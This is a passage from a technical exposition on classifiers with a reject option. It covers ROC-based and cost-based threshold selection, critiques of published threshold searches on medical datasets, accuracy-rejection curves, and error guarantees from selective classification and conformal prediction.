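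The ten invented cases from the first section, four positive and six negative, illustrate the procedure. Lowering the threshold past A and B raises the true positive rate to 0.5 without any false positives. Lowering it past C, D, E and F moves the curve in steps to a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0.33. The remaining cases are all negative. The hull therefore rises vertically to (0, 0.5), continues with a slope of 1.5 to (0.33, 1), and runs flat to (1, 1).

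With the costs from the worked case, the slope is 0.7/0.3 · 6/4 = 3.5 for the upper threshold and 0.3/4.7 · 6/4 = 0.096 for the lower one. The line with slope 3.5 touches the hull at (0, 0.5), which puts the upper threshold between B and C. The flatter line touches it at (0.33, 1), which puts the lower threshold between F and G. The classifier rejects C, D, E and F at a total cost of 1.2 and makes no errors. Without rejection, the best single threshold produces two false positives at a cost of 2. Thresholds of −0.3 and 1, the last pair in the earlier table, reject the same four cases.

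Santos-Pereira and Pires (2005), in *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves*, used the slope of the ROC curve to connect Tortorella's method with a generalised form of Chow's rule. The slope at any score is the frequency of that score among positive cases divided by its frequency among negative ones. Multiplying it by P/N gives the odds that a case with this score is positive. In the example, the slope of 3.5 gives odds of 3.5 · 4/6 = 2.33, which is 0.7/0.3, or a probability of 70%. The lower slope gives odds of 0.064, or a probability of 6%. The two methods therefore choose the same band when the probabilities are exact and rise with the score.

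In *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules*, Marrocco, Molinara and Tortorella (2007) compared Chow's rule with the ROC-based rule experimentally and concluded that Chow's rule is inappropriate if the probability estimates are unreliable. A support vector classifier can therefore benefit more from a method that needs only the order of its scores.

### Tortorella's diabetes example

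Tortorella tried the method on records of 768 women of Pima heritage, 268 of whom had diabetes. His classifier was a small neural network with an output between 0 and 1. He trained it on 80% of the records and divided the rest, about 154, between drawing the ROC curve and testing the result. He also counted gains for correct predictions, and compared seven settings in which every rejection cost 12.5:

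| Setting | Gain from a correct positive / negative | Cost of a false negative / false positive | Slope for lower threshold | Slope for upper threshold | Thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 400 / 200 | 50 / 25 | 10.57 | 0.06 | no rejection |
| b | 200 / 100 | 50 / 25 | 5.60 | 0.11 | no rejection |
| c | 100 / 50 | 50 / 25 | 3.11 | 0.21 | no rejection |
| d | 50 / 25 | 50 / 25 | 1.87 | 0.37 | no rejection |
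| e | 50 / 25 | 100 / 50 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.20 and 0.25 |
| f | 50 / 25 | 200 / 100 | 0.37 | 2.61 | 0.10 and 0.70 |
| g | 50 / 25 | 400 / 200 | 0.18 | 5.60 | 0.10 and 0.90 |

The slope for the upper threshold has to be steeper than the slope for the lower one, and this was true in only three settings. In setting f, for example, the upper slope was 2.61, which lies between the slopes of two neighbouring edges of the hull, 2.89 and 1.92. The corner where these edges meet corresponds to an output of 0.70, which half of the diabetic women and 10% of the healthy women exceeded.

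The gains from correct predictions explain why rejection failed in the first four settings. Pietraszek (2007), in *On the use of ROC analysis for the optimization of abstaining classifiers*, proved that adding a constant to all the costs for one true class leaves the best thresholds unchanged. One can therefore set the gain from a correct prediction to zero and add the lost gain to the cost of every other decision for that class. In setting a, rejecting a diabetic woman then costs 412.5 and missing her diabetes costs 450. For a healthy woman, rejection costs 212.5 and a false diagnosis costs 225. Dividing the rejection cost by the error cost for each class gives two fractions that add up to 1.86, far above the limit of 1. In setting e they add up to 0.92, so rejection is only just worthwhile.

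This calculation assumes that a rejection loses the whole gain from a correct diagnosis. In practice, a rejected patient would have another test, which might well give the correct diagnosis. If that test were always right, a rejection would cost only the 12.5 for the test, and rejecting some cases could be worthwhile in all seven settings.

Without rejection, Tortorella's utilities, the average value per patient, run from 196.1 in setting a down to 17.3 in setting d. For the other three he printed utilities with and without rejection, but the two columns are not comparable. The figures with rejection add the averages for diabetic and healthy women without weighting them by the size of each group. The figures without rejection are weighted, but they match the error rates on the data that set the thresholds and not those on the test data. Recalculating both from the printed test rates, with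 the correct weights, gives a different picture:

| Setting | Printed utility without / with rejection | Recalculated utility without / with rejection | Rejection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e | 9.2 / 16.1 | 3.9 / 5.0 | 17% |
| f | −7.2 / −4.0 | −16.0 / −3.9 | 49% |
| g | −40.0 / −26.1 | −55.7 / −10.7 | 62% |

(For settings a to d, the paper also swaps the columns for the false negative and true negative rates.)

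Rejection still helps in all three settings. The benefit is small in setting e. In the other two settings, it is much larger than the printed values, and the network leaves about half or more of the patients undecided. The exact values are uncertain because there are so few test cases.

### Tests on support vector classifiers and other models

*A ROC-based Reject Rule for Support Vector Machines* (Tortorella, 2003) applied the method to support vector classifiers with different kernels on several public datasets. A longer paper, *Reducing the Classification Cost of Support Vector Classifiers through a ROC-based Reject Rule* (2004), added many tests and assessed the differences with the Wilcoxon rank sum test, which compares two sets of results by their ranks. Both papers found the method effective at reducing classification cost. *A ROC-based Reject Rule for Dichotomizers* (Tortorella, 2005)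 reached the same conclusion for several other types of two-class classifier.

Pietraszek tested separate thresholds for each class on a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probability model, rather than on a support vector classifier. He used 15 public datasets, three ratios between the error costs and four rejection costs, which gave 180 combinations. In 152 of them, the classifier with two thresholds had a significantly lower cost than the same classifier with the best single threshold.

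He also found that the share of rejected cases was very sensitive to the rejection cost, which is often little more than a guess. A limit on the rejection rate can be easier to state. His example is a system that sorts alerts about possible computer break-ins. If 100 alerts arrive each minute and a human analyst can check 20, the classifier may reject at most 20%. The best thresholds under this limit minimise the cost of errors on the accepted alerts. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* covers both this model and the reverse, which limits the error on accepted cases and minimises the share rejected.

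A limit on rejections has much the same effect as a rejection cost. For a smooth ROC curve, thresholds from the earlier formulas satisfy Pietraszek's condition for the best pair at any rejection cost that is the same for both classes. Tightening the limit is therefore equivalent to raising that cost until few enough cases remain in the band. However, the two thresholds are no longer independent, because widening the band on one side leaves fewer rejections for the other. In Pietraszek's tests, the version with a limit lowered the cost in 179 of 180 combinations. That cost includes only errors on accepted cases, so the result does not show that the savings exceeded the cost of the rejections in those 179 combinations.

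### Rare classes

Minimising the total cost can leave a rare class with poor predictions. Suppose a classifier accepts 900 healthy patients and misclassifies 9, and accepts 20 sick patients and misclassifies 10. The error rate on accepted cases is 19 in 920, about 2%, but half of the sick patients who received a prediction were misclassified. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) warns of this weakness in a pooled error rate and measures the error separately for the accepted cases of each true class.

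*Learning to reject meets longtail learning* applied Chow's rule to a neural network trained on many common classes and some rare ones with 20 or fewer training examples each. The rule worked substantially better for the common classes. Rules of a different form, designed to minimise the average of the two groups' error rates, narrowed the gap.

With two classes, a designer can reduce errors on the rare class by penalizing them more heavily. If the rare class is the positive one, the lower threshold falls, and fewer of its members receive a negative prediction. More healthy patients are then rejected too, which gives the specialists more cases to review.

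### Thresholds that vary by region

Two thresholds on the score cannot correct the order if the score places less reliable cases farther from the boundary than more reliable ones. In the earlier one-feature example, 600 cases close to the boundary have a 2% chance of error and 400 distant ones have a 30% chance. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2, the classifier should reject only the distant cases, at an average cost of 0.092 per case. Any band around the hyperplane wide enough to reject the distant cases also rejects the reliable ones closer to it.

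The ROC method at least does not raise the average cost in this example. The curve has dents where the distant cases lie, and the hull bridges them, leaving a single corner at a score of zero. Both lines touch the hull there, so the two thresholds coincide and the classifier rejects nothing. The average cost stays at 0.132, whereas a band that rejected the 600 nearest cases would have raised it to 0.24.

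Separate thresholds for different regions of the input space can do better than a single one. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (Fischer, Hammer and Wersing, 2018) studies them for classifiers that store a few typical examples of each class, called prototypes, and give a new case the class of the nearest one. Each prototype's region contains the inputs closer to it than to any other prototype. Using a single threshold on the classifier's confidence assumes that a given value means the same in every region, which is often false. Fischer and colleagues therefore set one threshold per region, and developed an exact method for finding the best combination and a faster approximation with competitive accuracy.

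Local thresholds helped most with simple prototype classifiers. They helped less with advanced versions, which learn how much weight to give each feature when measuring distance. With rejection, those versions balanced accuracy against the number of rejections about as well as support vector classifiers did with probabilities from Platt's method. A flexible model can apparently learn much of what local thresholds would otherwise have to correct.

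A support vector classifier has no prototypes, so a designer would have to define the regions, for example by hospital or age group. In the one-feature example, two regions would be enough, one within 1 of the boundary and one beyond it. The classifier could then accept every case in the near region and reject every case in the far one, which lowers the average cost to 0.092. Each region needs enough labelled cases of both classes to set its own thresholds, which limits the number of regions. With 154 held-out records, as in Tortorella's diabetes example, ten equal regions would have about 15 records each, with only about five from women with diabetes.

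## Fixing the rejection region after training

A designer without reliable probabilities can also set the thresholds by calculating the loss for several candidate pairs on labelled cases and keeping the pair with the lowest loss. Rocha Filho and colleagues did this in a paper published at a Brazilian conference in 2023. The paper is about explaining rejections, and they do not present the experiments as an evaluation of the classifier. But they print enough numbers, including the weights for one medical dataset, for a reader to check what the procedure does.

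### A search over 100 pairs

They scale every feature to the range from 0 to 1 and train a linear support vector classifier with C = 1 on 70% of the data. Then they take the highest and lowest scores among the training cases and form 100 pairs of thresholds, for i = 1 to 100:

t+ = (i/100) · highest score

t− = (i/100) · lowest score

For each pair they compute, again on the training cases,

E + 0.24 · R

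where E is the accepted-case error and R the rejection rate. The pair with the lowest total becomes the rejection region. The 0.24 is the rejection cost.

The ten invented cases from the first section have a highest score of 2.3 and a lowest of −2.0, so i = 10 gives thresholds of 0.23 and −0.20. Many values of i reject the same cases:

| i | Rejected | Accepted-case error | Rejection rate | Total |
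| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | none | 30% | 0% | 0.300 |
| 5 to 8 | F | 22.2% | 10% | 0.246 |
| 9 to 19 | E, F | 12.5% | 20% | 0.173 |
| 20 to 30 | E, F, G | 14.3% | 30% | 0.215 |
| 31 to 39 | D, E, F, G | 16.7% | 40% | 0.263 |
| 40 to 69 | C to H | 0% | 60% | 0.144 |
| 70 to 99 | B to I | 0% | 80% | 0.192 |

At i = 100 the classifier rejects every case, so the error on accepted cases is undefined. The search selects i = 40, with thresholds of 0.92 and −0.80, at which the classifier rejects six cases out of ten.

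### Results on six datasets

Rocha Filho and colleagues report these thresholds and test results:

| Dataset | t− | t+ | Accuracy without rejection | Accuracy on accepted cases | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris flowers | −0.016 | 0.035 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Vertebral column | −0.333 | 0.840 | 76.34% | 89.65% | 47.92% |
| Diabetes | −1.159 | 0.831 | 76.62% | 92.20% | 59.59% |
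| Wine | −0.026 | 0.024 | 96.29% | 96.29% | 0.56% |
| Breast cancer | −0.491 | 0.237 | 97.66% | 98.76% | 4.02% |
| Sonar | −0.329 | 0.204 | 74.60% | 79.59% | 20.00% |

(The rejection rates do not all correspond to whole numbers of test cases. For example, 47.92% of the 93 vertebral column test patients would be 44.6 people.)

The large gains were on the vertebral column and diabetes data, where the classifier passes about half or more of the patients to someone else. On the iris and wine data there was almost nothing to gain, and the search probably chose i = 1, the narrowest band on the list, which has no pair that turns rejection off.

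*Diagnostic of Pathology on the Vertebral Column with Embedded Reject Option*, by Rocha Neto, Sousa and colleagues, describes the source of the vertebral column data. Henrique da Mota, a doctor training in spine surgery in Lyon, took six measurements from side-view X-rays of 310 people. Of these, 100 were volunteers with healthy spines, 60 had undergone surgery for a slipped disc, and 150 for spondylolisthesis, in which one vertebra slides out of line with the next. The two groups of patients make up the positive class. Labelling everyone ill would therefore be right 68% of the time, not far below the classifier's 76.34% without rejection.

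### A rejected patient

The paper lists every feature value for one rejected patient. The feature names below follow the order in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Vertebral Column* (2011), the public copy of the data.

| Measurement | Scaled value | Weight | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pelvic incidence (angle) | 0.251 | 0.729 | 0.183 |
| Pelvic tilt | 0.424 | 1.978 | 0.839 |
| Lumbar lordosis angle | 0.721 | 0.857 | 0.618 |
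| Sacral slope | 0.200 | −0.325 | −0.065 |
| Pelvic radius | 0.719 | −3.429 | −2.467 |
| Grade of slipping | 0.154 | 2.435 | 0.374 |

The products add up to −0.517, and adding the intercept of 1.100 gives a score of 0.583. Without a reject option, the classifier would have labeled this patient ill. Because 0.583 lies between −0.333 and 0.840, the classifier makes no prediction. A patient with a score of −0.583 would be equally far from the hyperplane, but the classifier would label that patient healthy.

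The length of w is 4.793, so the patient lies 0.122 from the hyperplane. The rejection region is (0.840 + 0.333)/4.793 = 0.245 wide in scaled feature units, with 0.175 on the positive side and 0.070 on the negative side. Small differences in measurement can move a patient across an edge of the region. If this patient's pelvic radius were 0.64 instead of 0.72, with everything else unchanged, the classifier would declare the patient ill. The patient would need a pelvic radius of 0.99, close to the top of the scale, to be declared healthy.

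### Thresholds that move together

Every pair on the list has the same ratio between its two thresholds, because i multiplies both. On the vertebral column data, the upper threshold is 2.52 times as far from zero as the lower one only because the highest training score was 2.52 times as far from zero as the lowest. A single patient with extreme measurements can determine that ratio.

The asymmetry between the two class thresholds is therefore unrelated to the costs of the two errors. A higher cost for missed disease should lower t− and leave t+ unchanged, but this search cannot make that adjustment.

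In the invented example, the pairing causes G and H to be rejected unnecessarily. The thresholds of −0.3 and 1 from the first section avoid these rejections and reduce the total from 0.144 to 0.096.

Trying every pairing of the 100 upper and 100 lower thresholds would take 10,000 evaluations, which a computer finishes in moments for datasets of this size. If the total included errors as a share of all cases, the designer could find the two thresholds separately, as with the ROC curve, and would not need to try every pairing.

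### Two ways of counting errors

Rocha Filho and colleagues attribute their total to Chow, but Chow counts errors as a share of all cases, as do Sousa and Cardoso. A rejection cost of 0.24 means that one rejection is as bad as 0.24 errors only when errors are counted this way.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, a classifier with a narrow rejection band accepts 500 and misclassifies 50 of them. With a wide band, it accepts 200 and misclassifies 5.

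| Band | Accepted-case error + 0.24 · R | Errors among all cases + 0.24 · R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 0.100 + 0.120 = 0.220 | 0.050 + 0.120 = 0.170 |
| Wide | 0.025 + 0.192 = 0.217 | 0.005 + 0.192 = 0.197 |

The wide band rejects 300 more patients than the narrow band and avoids 45 errors. If each rejection counts as 0.24 of an error, those rejections are as bad as 72 errors, so the narrow band is better. The wide band scores better under the accepted-case version.

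A little calculus shows where the two versions part. Under Chow's total, rejecting a few more cases pays if their chance of error is above 0.24. Under the accepted-case version, it pays if their chance of error is above

E + 0.24 · (1 − R)

For a classifier that is wrong 24% of the time and rejects nothing, the error rate required for rejection is 48%. Even cases almost on the hyperplane barely meet this requirement, since a well-placed boundary misclassifies at most about half of them. Once the band rejects 80% of cases and the error rate on accepted cases has dropped to 2.5%, the required rate is only 7%. The requirement is therefore too strict for the first rejections and too lenient for later ones, so the search may end up rejecting almost no cases or a great many.

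The published test results give these totals:

| Dataset | No rejection | Published band, accepted-case version | Published band, Chow's version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vertebral column | 0.237 | 0.219 | 0.169 |
| Diabetes | 0.234 | 0.221 | 0.175 |
| Sonar | 0.254 | 0.252 | 0.211 |
| Breast cancer | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

Rejecting nearly everything gives a loss of about 0.24 in either version, provided the few accepted predictions are right. In the accepted-case version, rejecting nobody, half the patients or almost all of them therefore looks about equally good on the vertebral column and diabetes data, and a few different patients in the training set could change which option is chosen. Chow's version separates the three options clearly, and it shows a larger benefit from the published bands than the procedure's own total does.

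The reduction in cost still depends on how good the original classifier was. Rocha Neto and colleagues had earlier used the vertebral column data with the same rejection cost, the middle of the three they tried. They chose C by cross-validation and averaged over 100 random splits. Trained on 80% of the data, their linear support vector classifier was 84.3% accurate without rejection, which is a cost of 0.157. This is already lower than the 0.169 that Rocha Filho and colleagues reached with nearly half the patients rejected. Adding thresholds after training lowered Rocha Neto and colleagues' cost to 0.112. (Their table prints what appears to be 100 minus the cost in percentage points, or 88.8.) The amount of training data does not explain the difference between the two studies, since Rocha Neto and colleagues' classifier was 85.0% accurate when trained on 40% of the data. Rocha Filho and colleagues'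 fixed value of C may be responsible, or an unlucky split, because their results come from one division of the data.

### The same cost with another classifier

Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, kept the rejection cost of 0.24 and the accepted-case total but used logistic regression, another linear classifier, on ten datasets. For credit card fraud they lowered the cost to 0.04, because no test case was rejected at 0.24. They no longer seem to have tied the thresholds together. On the breast cancer data the thresholds were −0.01 and 0.97. If these had been tied, the highest training score would have been 97 times as far from zero as the lowest, which is hard to believe.

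| Dataset | Rejected, support vector classifier | Rejected, logistic regression | Logistic regression accuracy, without and with rejection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vertebral column | 47.92% | 37.63% | 76.34% and 86.21% |
| Diabetes | 59.59% | 1.30% | 74.46% and 75.00% |
| Breast cancer | 4.02% | 19.88% | 93.57% and 98.54% |
| Sonar | 20.00% | 71.43% | 68.25% and 94.44% |

On the diabetes data, one classifier makes no prediction for three in five women, and the other makes none for 3 of 231. Without rejection, the two are about equally accurate, and the stated penalty for a rejection is the same. Their different score scales and lists of candidate thresholds could also contribute to the gap, but one would expect a gap this large from a total that changes little as the thresholds move.

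The banknote data in the same paper show a different problem. Of 412 test notes, the classifier rejected 242 and was right about 161 of the other 170. Without rejection it was right about 253, so it would have classified only 92 of the 242 rejected notes correctly, or 38%. The rejection band ran from −0.35 to 0.01, almost entirely on the negative side. Moving the cut-off from the usual zero to near −0.35 would have raised the accuracy from 61% to about 75% without rejecting any notes. Checking how often the classifier would have been right about the cases it rejects can reveal this problem. If the rate is well below half, the cut-off is in the wrong place, and a better one would reduce the specialists' work.

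### Thresholds chosen on training scores

Both papers choose the thresholds on the cases that trained the classifier. Training fitted the hyperplane to those cases, so the classifier makes fewer errors on them than it will on new ones, and the search tends to choose thresholds that reject too few cases. Picking the best of 100 threshold pairs also makes the result look better than it is, because the lowest total is partly due to luck.

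The sonar data, with 60 features and only 208 cases, are the most prone to this. The chosen band has a total of 0.252 on the test cases. The search must have found a lower total on the training cases, because a band that rejects all but the most extreme cases would have a total of at most 0.24 there if it classified those correctly. Some of the difference could be due to chance, since there are only about 63 test cases.

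Searching on held-out data removes the bias but leaves fewer cases for training. With 310 patients, a fifth of the data would contain about 20 healthy people, so each one misclassified would add five percentage points to that class's error rate. Cross-validation uses the data more fully. Five-fold cross-validation, for example, would give all 217 training patients in the vertebral column experiment a score from a classifier trained without them, and the designer could search for the thresholds on the combined scores. The five hyperplanes differ slightly from the final one, so the thresholds still need to be checked on separate test cases.

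### Which patients receive a prediction

For each whole dataset, training and test cases together, Rocha Filho and colleagues also count the predictions of each kind:

| Dataset | Truly negative / positive | Predicted negative | Rejected | Predicted positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vertebral column | 100 / 210 | 22 | 139 | 149 |
| Diabetes | 500 / 268 | 232 | 474 | 62 |

The classifier labels only 22 of the 310 people in the vertebral column data as healthy, although 100 of the 310 are healthy. At least 78 healthy people are therefore either passed to a specialist or labelled as ill. In the diabetes data, the classifier instead labels too few people as ill, identifying at most 62 of the 268 women with diabetes.

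An accuracy of 89.65% on accepted cases does not show how the errors are divided between healthy and ill people. If the same error rate held for all 171 people who received a prediction, about 18 predictions would be wrong. The published figures allow all 18 to be healthy people declared ill, in which case the classifier would have accepted 40 healthy people and misdiagnosed 45% of them. They also allow all 18 to be ill people declared healthy, in which case 18 of the 22 people declared healthy would be ill.

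*Classification with reject option for software defect prediction*, by Mesquita, Rocha and colleagues (2016), dealt with unequal classes directly. Rocha Filho and colleagues cite it as the source of their method, but its classifiers are extreme learning machines, neural networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. *A machine learning approach to identify and prioritize college students at risk*, by Barbosa, Santos and Gomes (2017), adopted its design and describes it as using two separate classifiers that have to agree, rather than thresholds on a single score.

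Because most software modules have no defects, Mesquita and colleagues built one version of their classifier to maximise accuracy and another to maximise the F-measure. The F-measure combines precision, the share of flagged modules that are defective, with recall, the share of defective modules that are flagged. On five open-source projects, the F-measure version had lower accuracy at several rejection rates but clearly the best F-measure. A search for support vector rejection thresholds could also maximise the F-measure.

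A small table of errors by class can be more useful than an overall rate. Barbosa and colleagues tried to predict which computer science students would drop out of a Brazilian university. Among 32 recent students, the system rejected 4 and was right about 20 of the other 28, or 71%. All eight errors were students still enrolled whom it had marked as likely to leave, so it misclassified no dropouts. Each of those eight students had failed at least three courses. For a university deciding whom to counsel, the system is much better than its 71% accuracy implies.

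### Accuracy-rejection curves

A single rejection band and its accuracy also depend on the chosen rejection cost. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, recommend plotting the accuracy on accepted cases against the rejection rate, from 0% to 100%. The curve starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy and by convention ends at 100% accuracy, when every case is rejected. A hospital that can review 20% of its patients can read off the accuracy at that rejection rate, and a hospital that needs 95% accuracy can find the lowest rejection rate that achieves it.

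For the ten invented cases, rejecting those nearest the decision boundary first gives accuracies on the remaining cases of 70%, 78%, 88%, 86%, 83% and 80% for zero to five rejections. Rejecting the sixth case, C, raises the accuracy to 100%. The fall between two and five rejections is hard to guess from any one point. With two separate thresholds, several bands can give the same rejection rate, so the designer should plot the best band for each rate.

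Curves of accuracy against rejection rate also matter when choosing between classifiers. Nadeem and colleagues tested five types on real and simulated gene-expression data, and found that the best one without rejection was often not the best with it. In one simulation with 50 training cases and 10,000 test cases, a support vector classifier with a radial kernel had about 87% accuracy without rejection, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had 85%. When both rejected half the cases, the random forest was more accurate. A linear support vector classifier and linear discriminant analysis, an older method that also draws a flat boundary, were equally accurate without rejection. The support vector classifier was more accurate at rejection rates between about 3% and 45%, and discriminant analysis was more accurate at higher rates.

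Rocha Neto and colleagues' curves for the vertebral column data show that a classifier trained on 80% of the data classified every accepted patient correctly when it passed half the patients to an expert. At almost the same rejection rate, the later procedure misclassified one in ten of the patients it accepted.

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that the area under the equivalent curve for errors is the expected accepted-case error if someone picks the rejection rate at random, which few hospitals would do. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this area gives too much weight to confident errors. With ten cases, an error on the most confident prediction adds 0.29 to the area, because it remains among the accepted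 cases at every step while their number shrinks to one. An error on the least confident prediction adds 0.01. Plotting wrong accepted predictions as a share of all cases lowers the first figure to 0.10 and leaves the second at 0.01. This change altered the ranking of confidence measures on five of the six datasets they tested. They still consider the accepted-case error informative for choosing one working threshold, since it is the risk to a patient whose prediction the system has accepted.

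None of these areas measures the two classes separately. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) instead plots precision and recall against the share of accepted cases, to show errors that accuracy hides when the classes are very unequal in size. *Stacked Confusion Reject Plots (SCORE)* (2024) is another attempt to show what accuracy curves hide. For the vertebral column data, a recall curve for healthy people would have shown how many of them the classifier recognises at each rejection rate.

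### Recent procedures

Trying a list of thresholds is still common, but several recent papers do not use the training scores in the search. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) tests a model that must choose one of three candidate answers or reject them all. The search covers every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and uses 20 development problems, each in one version that includes the right answer and one that does not. The two versions count equally, so doing well on only one is not enough for a threshold to be chosen. The chosen threshold is then applied unchanged to the evaluation problems.

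Valeriano, Marzagão and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare*, remove the training cases that several different algorithms find hard to classify, then convert the classifier's outputs into probabilities with an S-shaped curve like Platt's. They reject a case if the probability of its more likely class falls below a threshold. They choose the threshold on validation data by minimising a total that combines the rejection rate, the model's confidence and the F-measure averaged over both classes, so neglecting the smaller class raises the total. A single threshold on the probability of the more likely class still treats both kinds of error alike. Valeriano and colleagues warn that filtering can discard rare cases that matter clinically.

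Other recent work starts, as Pietraszek did, from a limit on rejections. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) suggests setting the threshold so that the rejection rate on validation data matches the share of cases people can handle. This needs no labels, because rejections can be counted without knowing which predictions are right. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) trains logistic regression on 40% of the data and uses another 40%, without labels, to hold rejections to targets between 1.25% and 20%. For a support vector classifier with two thresholds, a target rejection rate fixes only how many cases lie between them. Deciding how to divide those rejections between the two sides still requires labelled cases.

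A small gain from rejection may be due to chance even when the thresholds are set on held-out data. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) set a separate threshold for each disease on held-out images, then resampled the test results many times to see how much the gains varied. The improvement was clear for some diseases, but for others the results with and without rejection overlapped so much that the apparent gain could have come from the particular images in the test set.

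## What a fixed threshold can guarantee

Suppose a designer fixes both thresholds, applies them to new held-out data and finds no errors among 60 accepted cases. The true error rate on accepted cases, b, could still be above zero. The chance of 60 correct predictions is (1 − b)^60, which falls to 5% when b is 4.9%. The designer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate on accepted cases is below 4.9%. One error among the 60 would raise this limit to 7.7%.

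The limit is higher if the designer also used the same cases to choose the threshold. If the designer tried 100 thresholds, as in the grid search described earlier, a simple correction divides the 5% risk of a false statement by 100. The limit is then 11.9%, the value of b at which (1 − b)^60 equals 0.05%. The correction is cautious because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same cases.

Both limits apply to the average accepted case. The chance of error for an individual patient may be much higher, and *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* points out that nobody can measure it unless several patients have identical feature values.

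### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a target error rate and search for the threshold that accepts the most cases while meeting it. Their procedure needs a trained classifier, a measure of confidence and a labelled sample:

1. Sort the sample by confidence. For a support vector classifier, this can be distance from the hyperplane.
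2. Accept the more confident half and count the errors.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate from that count, after dividing the permitted risk of a false statement by the number of steps in the search.
4. If the limit is below the target, move the threshold halfway towards accepting everything. Otherwise, move it halfway towards rejecting everything.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time.

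With 1,000 cases, the search takes ten steps. Suppose the target error rate is 5% and the confidence level is 95%. If the first 500 accepted cases contain 10 errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 4.2%, so the next step accepts 750. If those contain 34 errors, the limit is 6.9%, so the search goes back to accepting 625.

Searching 100 thresholds this way takes seven steps. Dividing by seven would lower the limit in the opening example from 11.9% to 7.9%, but the proof doesn't justify this smaller correction. It assumes the designer fixed each threshold in advance, whereas from the second step onwards the labels determine which threshold comes next. Dividing by the number of thresholds the search could reach is safe. Choosing the threshold on one set of cases and counting errors on another is also safe, and needs no correction.

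Geifman and El-Yaniv tested neural networks on three image collections. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, they used 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to test it. With a target error rate of 1% and a stated confidence of 99.9%, the network accepted 78.6% of the test images and misclassified 0.92% of those. In all 38 reported settings, the test error stayed below the printed limit.

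But those limits are tighter than the formula allows. The printed rates for the 1% target imply 31 errors among 3,911 accepted images in the sample used to set the threshold. At 99.9% confidence, that count gives a limit of about 1.3%, or 1.5% if the 0.1% chance of failure is divided across the 13 steps of the search. The printed limit of 0.99% holds with only about 88% confidence. The networks performed well, but guaranteeing at most 1% error with 99.9% confidence would have required more rejections.

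The procedure sets one threshold on confidence. To set separate upper and lower thresholds, a designer can run it once on the positive predictions and once on the negative ones, giving each run half the allowed risk of a false guarantee. This limits the error rate among positive predictions and among negative predictions.

### Conformal prediction as a way to reject

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of possible labels, to obtain a guarantee. The method tries each of the two labels in turn and drops it if the case, with that label, would look stranger than nearly all the held-out cases. It predicts the remaining label if there is exactly one, and rejects the case if both or neither remain.

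A very low score from a support vector classifier is unusual for a positive case, and a very high score is unusual for a negative one. Suppose there are 99 held-out cases of each class and the designer tolerates a 5% error in each. The method then drops the positive label when a score is below the fifth-lowest score among the held-out positive cases, and drops the negative label when a score is above the fifth-highest among the held-out negative cases. When the classes overlap, these two scores are the lower and upper thresholds, and cases between them keep both labels.

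The guarantee holds because a new positive case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of positive scores, so it has a 5% chance of being among the lowest five. This requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out and new cases is equally probable, as it is when cases are drawn at random from an unchanging population. The classifier need not be accurate, but a poor one produces a wide rejection region, and the guarantee does not limit rejections. In one of Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues' experiments, a nearest-neighbour method never gave a single label to more than about 40% of cases, so it rejected at least about 60%.

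The 5% is a share of all cases, including rejected ones. An empty set always counts as an error and a set with both labels never does, so the accepted-case error is

(ε − share of empty sets) / share of sets with one label

where ε is the tolerated error. If 60% of cases keep one label, 40% keep both and none keep neither, tolerating 5% gives an accepted-case error of 5/60, or 8.3%. Both shares can be counted without knowing the true labels of the new cases, so a designer can estimate the error for many values of ε before choosing one.

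Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat a set with both labels as ambiguity rejection and an empty set as novelty rejection. The term "novelty rejection" does not suit the scores used here. Empty sets appear only when the classes are so well separated that the cut-off for dropping the positive label is above the one for dropping the negative label. Cases with empty sets then have scores between the two cut-offs, just as cases with both labels do otherwise. An unfamiliar input far from the hyperplane keeps one label, so it is not rejected.

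The thresholds above come from a separate ranking of cases for each class, so the 5% guarantee holds for positive and negative cases separately. With a single ranking of all cases, it holds only on average. If 5% of patients are ill, a method could misclassify every ill patient and still meet a 5% limit. Even with separate rankings, the guarantee does not determine the error rate among accepted cases from each true class, because the number of empty sets in each class is unknown for new, unlabelled cases. Assuming that there are no empty sets gives a cautious estimate of this error rate.

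The 5% is also an average over all the held-out samples that the designer might have drawn. A particular pair of frozen thresholds can do worse. To guarantee an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues run the method at the stricter level

ε − √(ln(1/δ) / 2h)

where h is the number of held-out cases. With 500 cases and 95% confidence, the second term is 5.5 percentage points, so guaranteeing 10% means running at 4.5%. Their formula for the accepted-case error then uses the 4.5%, but the guarantee covers only the original 10%. If 60% of cases keep one label and no set is empty, the correct limit is 10/60, or 16.7%, where their formula gives 7.5%.

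### Three ways to state the aim

A designer can set a penalty for each rejection, minimize rejections while capping the error rate on accepted cases, or minimize errors while capping the rejection rate. The penalty is often little more than a guess.

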